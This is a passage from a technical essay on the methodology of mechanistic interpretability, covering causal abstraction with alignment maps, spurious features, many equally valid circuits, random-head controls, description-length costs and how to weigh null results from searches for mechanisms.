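Passing an intervention test can also mean little if the researcher has too much freedom in choosing the interventions. In causal abstraction, a framework many studies use, the researcher proposes an algorithm with an intermediate variable and looks for the part of the network that holds it. Copying that part's activations from a run on one input into a run on another should change the network's answer in the same way that copying the variable changes the algorithm's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the two answers match.

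A variable rarely occupies its own neurons, so researchers first transform a layer's vector with a trained, reversible function called an alignment map. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if this map can be any reversible function, a network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. The proof needs fairly mild assumptions, such as that different inputs produce different vectors at every layer.

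An unrestricted map can pass a swap test even if the network never computes the algorithm's intermediate variable, because the map can work like a lookup table. Suppose there are four possible inputs, and each produces a different vector. The map can identify the input from its vector and store that identity in both the part the researcher will swap and the part that will stay. After a swap, the two parts together identify one of only 16 pairs of inputs. For each pair, the reverse map can return a vector that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires.

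The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that had not learned it. They used the indirect-object task and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the two names recur. With a complex enough map, they reached 100% agreement in Pythia models with random weights. In the 410-million-parameter version, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect agreement throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only at around step 3,000.

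The maps also worked on ordinary held-out sentences, so testing on those did not expose the problem. Accuracy was low when the test sentences contained new names. A good prediction test therefore has to change something the fitted map could have memorised.

### Limiting the maps to linear ones

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations, which did much better in the experiments on untrained models. Agreement under a linear map increased roughly as the 410-million-parameter model's ability did, and approached 100% only at the end of training. But agreement was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues say they have no formal argument for preferring linear maps.

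In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend causal abstraction by making the choice of permitted maps explicit. They argue that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of maps, and that the class should depend on how well the resulting explanation generalises and predicts. In a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, a rotation was enough to reveal the expected algorithm. They knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needs a non-linear map, though researchers have found such variables in small recurrent networks.

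Linear maps have a separate problem because they can connect a neuron that affects nothing to a direction that affects the model's output. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with an extra neuron that records the gender of a sentence's subject but affects nothing. Another direction in the same layer determines whether the next verb is singular or plural.

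For example, let the first coordinate record gender and the second control the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values giving "are". A sentence about a man gives (−3, −1), and one about a woman gives (3, −1). The model continues both with "is". Now suppose the researcher swaps only the component along the diagonal (1, 1), taking it from the woman's sentence:

$$(-3,-1) + \frac{(3,-1)\cdot(1,1) - (-3,-1)\cdot(1,1)}{2}\,(1,1) = (0,\,2).$$

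The verb changes to "are", as if the model used gender to choose it. Changing only the gender coordinate shows that this is wrong, because (3, −1) still gives "is". The same paper reports such spurious features in two real tasks, syntactic agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. It concludes that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement may not determine where a variable is located.

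### Many circuits for one behaviour

Several explanations can also fit equally well even without an elaborate map. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a feed-forward network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

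"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" reports 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each could be interpreted as a series of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. Starting from algorithms instead of circuits, the paper tested two and found 159 perfect ways to locate them in the network. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

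These networks are far smaller than a transformer and have no attention, and XOR has only four basic inputs on which explanations can disagree. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why. In a larger network trained to recognise handwritten digits, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. This is a good argument that a compact mechanism exists, since one short description that predicts the results of new interventions is enough to show that. But it doesn't establish that one particular list of heads is the mechanism. Two lists that fit the same data may predict different results when a head is altered, and altering that head is the only way to decide between them.

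### Random heads as a control

Researchers can test whether training built a mechanism into the heads by applying the same search to heads that were never trained. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas froze every head and feed-forward layer at its random starting values. They trained only the token and position embeddings and the final layer, which turns vectors into scores.

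| Task | Random, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Finding a marked item in a list | 100% | 100% | 7.5% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 100% | 100% | 26.6% |
| Judging whether brackets balance | 100% | 92.3% | 87.3% |

Some of the random heads even had attention patterns like those of induction heads. On modular addition, Zhong and Andreas describe the solution as Clock-like, with gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance both at 0.88. The distance irrelevance resembles that of the earlier learned-attention model, but the gradient symmetricity is closer to that of the constant-attention model, so the two measures give conflicting evidence.

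Transformers with random heads and trained embeddings still solve their tasks, so they can test whether training put a mechanism in the heads, but not whether a search would find heads in a network that computes nothing. If a search finds equally neat heads in the random model, neat heads are no evidence that training put a mechanism there, because the trained embeddings can exploit whatever the random heads do. The control works best for simple tasks, since random transformers stored much less arbitrary information than fully trained ones and had trouble imitating another network once that network's vectors had more than about 16 dimensions.

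A control model meant to have no computation at all should have untrained embeddings too. The unrestricted alignment maps fail this control because they matched untrained Pythia models perfectly.

### Counting the cost of a description

A longer description can usually fit more results, so researchers need to compare its length with the space it saves. Suppose someone runs 1,000 interventions, half of which change the model's answer. Recording the results one by one takes 1,000 bits. If a description predicts 95% of them, correcting its errors still takes about 286 bits, so it saves space only if stating it takes fewer than about 714 bits.

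| Hypothetical description | Bits to state it | Accuracy | Bits to correct errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A list of 5 heads out of 1,152 | 44 | 95% | 286 | 330 |
| A list of 443 heads out of 1,024 | about 1,000 | 100% | 0 | about 1,000 |
| One direction in a 1,024-dimensional space | 8,192 | 95% | 286 | 8,478 |

The long list saves no bits overall, even if it predicts every result. A list of heads also needs a rule for what the heads do, which takes more bits to state. The single direction takes 8,192 bits to state (1,024 numbers, at 8 bits each here), which makes it look like the worst option. But that total is fixed, and each further intervention saves 0.714 bits, so the direction gives a net saving after about 11,500 interventions.

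This method is a version of minimum description length, which researchers have used to judge classifiers trained on a network's internal vectors. It penalises a complex alignment map because the map counts as part of the explanation. It also favours a simple rule with a few exceptions over an elaborate rule with none. Geiger and colleagues similarly argue that a simple algorithm may explain a network better than one adjusted to copy the network's mistakes.

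The length of a description depends on the terms the researcher uses. Multiplication modulo a prime looked irregular until someone described it with exponents. Likewise, a mechanism can take a long description in terms of heads and a short one in terms of directions. Researchers can therefore use description length to rank the explanations they have thought of, but not to determine whether a shorter one exists.

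### What a null result is worth

A search that finds no mechanism is informative only if it would probably have found one that existed. To measure this, researchers need a positive control, which is a model with diffuse attention and a known mechanism planted in it. The single-cell study had no decisive control of this kind.

Such a model is fairly easy to build from a known computation that uses uniform attention, such as the bracket counter. Heads with identical attention weights act together as a single matrix, as in the constant-attention model that learned modular addition, so researchers can divide the counter among 16 heads in any proportions without changing what it computes. They can also add heads that do unrelated work. Someone who doesn't know where the mechanism is should then run the search with the same settings as before.

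One of the compiled circuits that Shi and colleagues tested computes the proportion of a symbol in a text, a task suited to averaging. They were able to recognise this circuit with their tests when it was supplied in advance. A positive control is harder because the search has to find the circuit without being given it.

Suppose researchers plant 20 mechanisms and the search finds a share $d$ of them. Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the real model has no mechanism, and let $s$ be the chance of a null result if that is true. After a null result, the probability of no mechanism is

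$$P(\text{none} \mid \text{null}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)(1-d)} .$$

With even prior odds and $s = 0.95$, a search that finds 18 of the 20 gives $0.95/(0.95+0.10)$, or about 90%. A search that finds only 4 gives $0.95/(0.95+0.80)$, or about 54%, barely above the prior of 50%.

| Planted mechanisms found | Probability of none, starting from 50% | Probability of none, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
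| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% |
| 10 of 20 | 66% | 32% |
| 4 of 20 | 54% | 23% |
| 0 of 20 | 49% | 19% |

The last column is for someone who thinks a mechanism is likely before the search, perhaps because the model generalises well. Even after a good search returns a null result, that person is left with a 30% chance that a mechanism exists. If the search finds no planted mechanisms, a null result slightly reduces the probability of "none", because that search would return a null result every time a mechanism was present.

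Twenty trials are also too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval for 18 out of 20 is about 68% to 99%, so the figure of 90% could be anywhere from 75% to 99%. A bigger uncertainty is whether the planted mechanisms resemble real ones. If real mechanisms are found half as often, the 90% falls to 63%.

The value of $s$ must also be estimated from controls, such as models trained to memorise random answers. If a search gives a false positive in one of 20 such models, $s$ is about 0.95. If the search also detects 90% of planted mechanisms and the prior odds are even, a positive result means a mechanism is about 95% likely to exist. An unrestricted alignment map finds a match whether or not there is a mechanism, so its success leaves the odds even.

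### Whether anyone can show that there is no mechanism

Any search for a hidden mechanism is limited because no general procedure can find the shortest description of an arbitrary set of results. Most long lists of random yes-or-no results have no description much shorter than themselves, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long lists. Fewer than one list in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. But this is a fact about lists in general, so it can't prove that the results from a particular trained model have no short description.

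Researchers can set a firm lower limit on the length of a description by training a model on random data they generate themselves. Zhong and Andreas also trained an ordinary transformer to memorise random 9-bit answers. It learned about 80% of 262,144 answers, which they count as 1.9 million bits. Any description that reproduces those answers must be roughly that long. The model's trained weights take 10.6 million bits at 16 bits per weight, so even here a description could be about a fifth as long as the weights. Nearly all of that description might be the table of answers, with only a short procedure for looking them up. There is no comparable lower limit for ordinary language tasks.

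An exhaustive search can rule out a whole class of explanations. Méloux and colleagues found no valid logic-gate explanation in some of their tiny networks, although those networks had learned their tasks. Their search was exhaustive only over certain logic gates and certain ways of assigning them to neurons. In a transformer, even sets of heads are too numerous to search exhaustively, so the result also depends on how well the search samples them.

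Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that every interpretability method also has a limit on how fine a structure it can detect, and treats anything finer as noise. A careful negative claim would therefore be, for example, that no set of up to 20 heads or of up to 50 directions predicts more than 70% of new interventions on this task, and that the same search found 18 of 20 planted mechanisms within those limits. That claim covers only mechanisms of one kind and size, so it would still be true if someone later found a short description in different terms.
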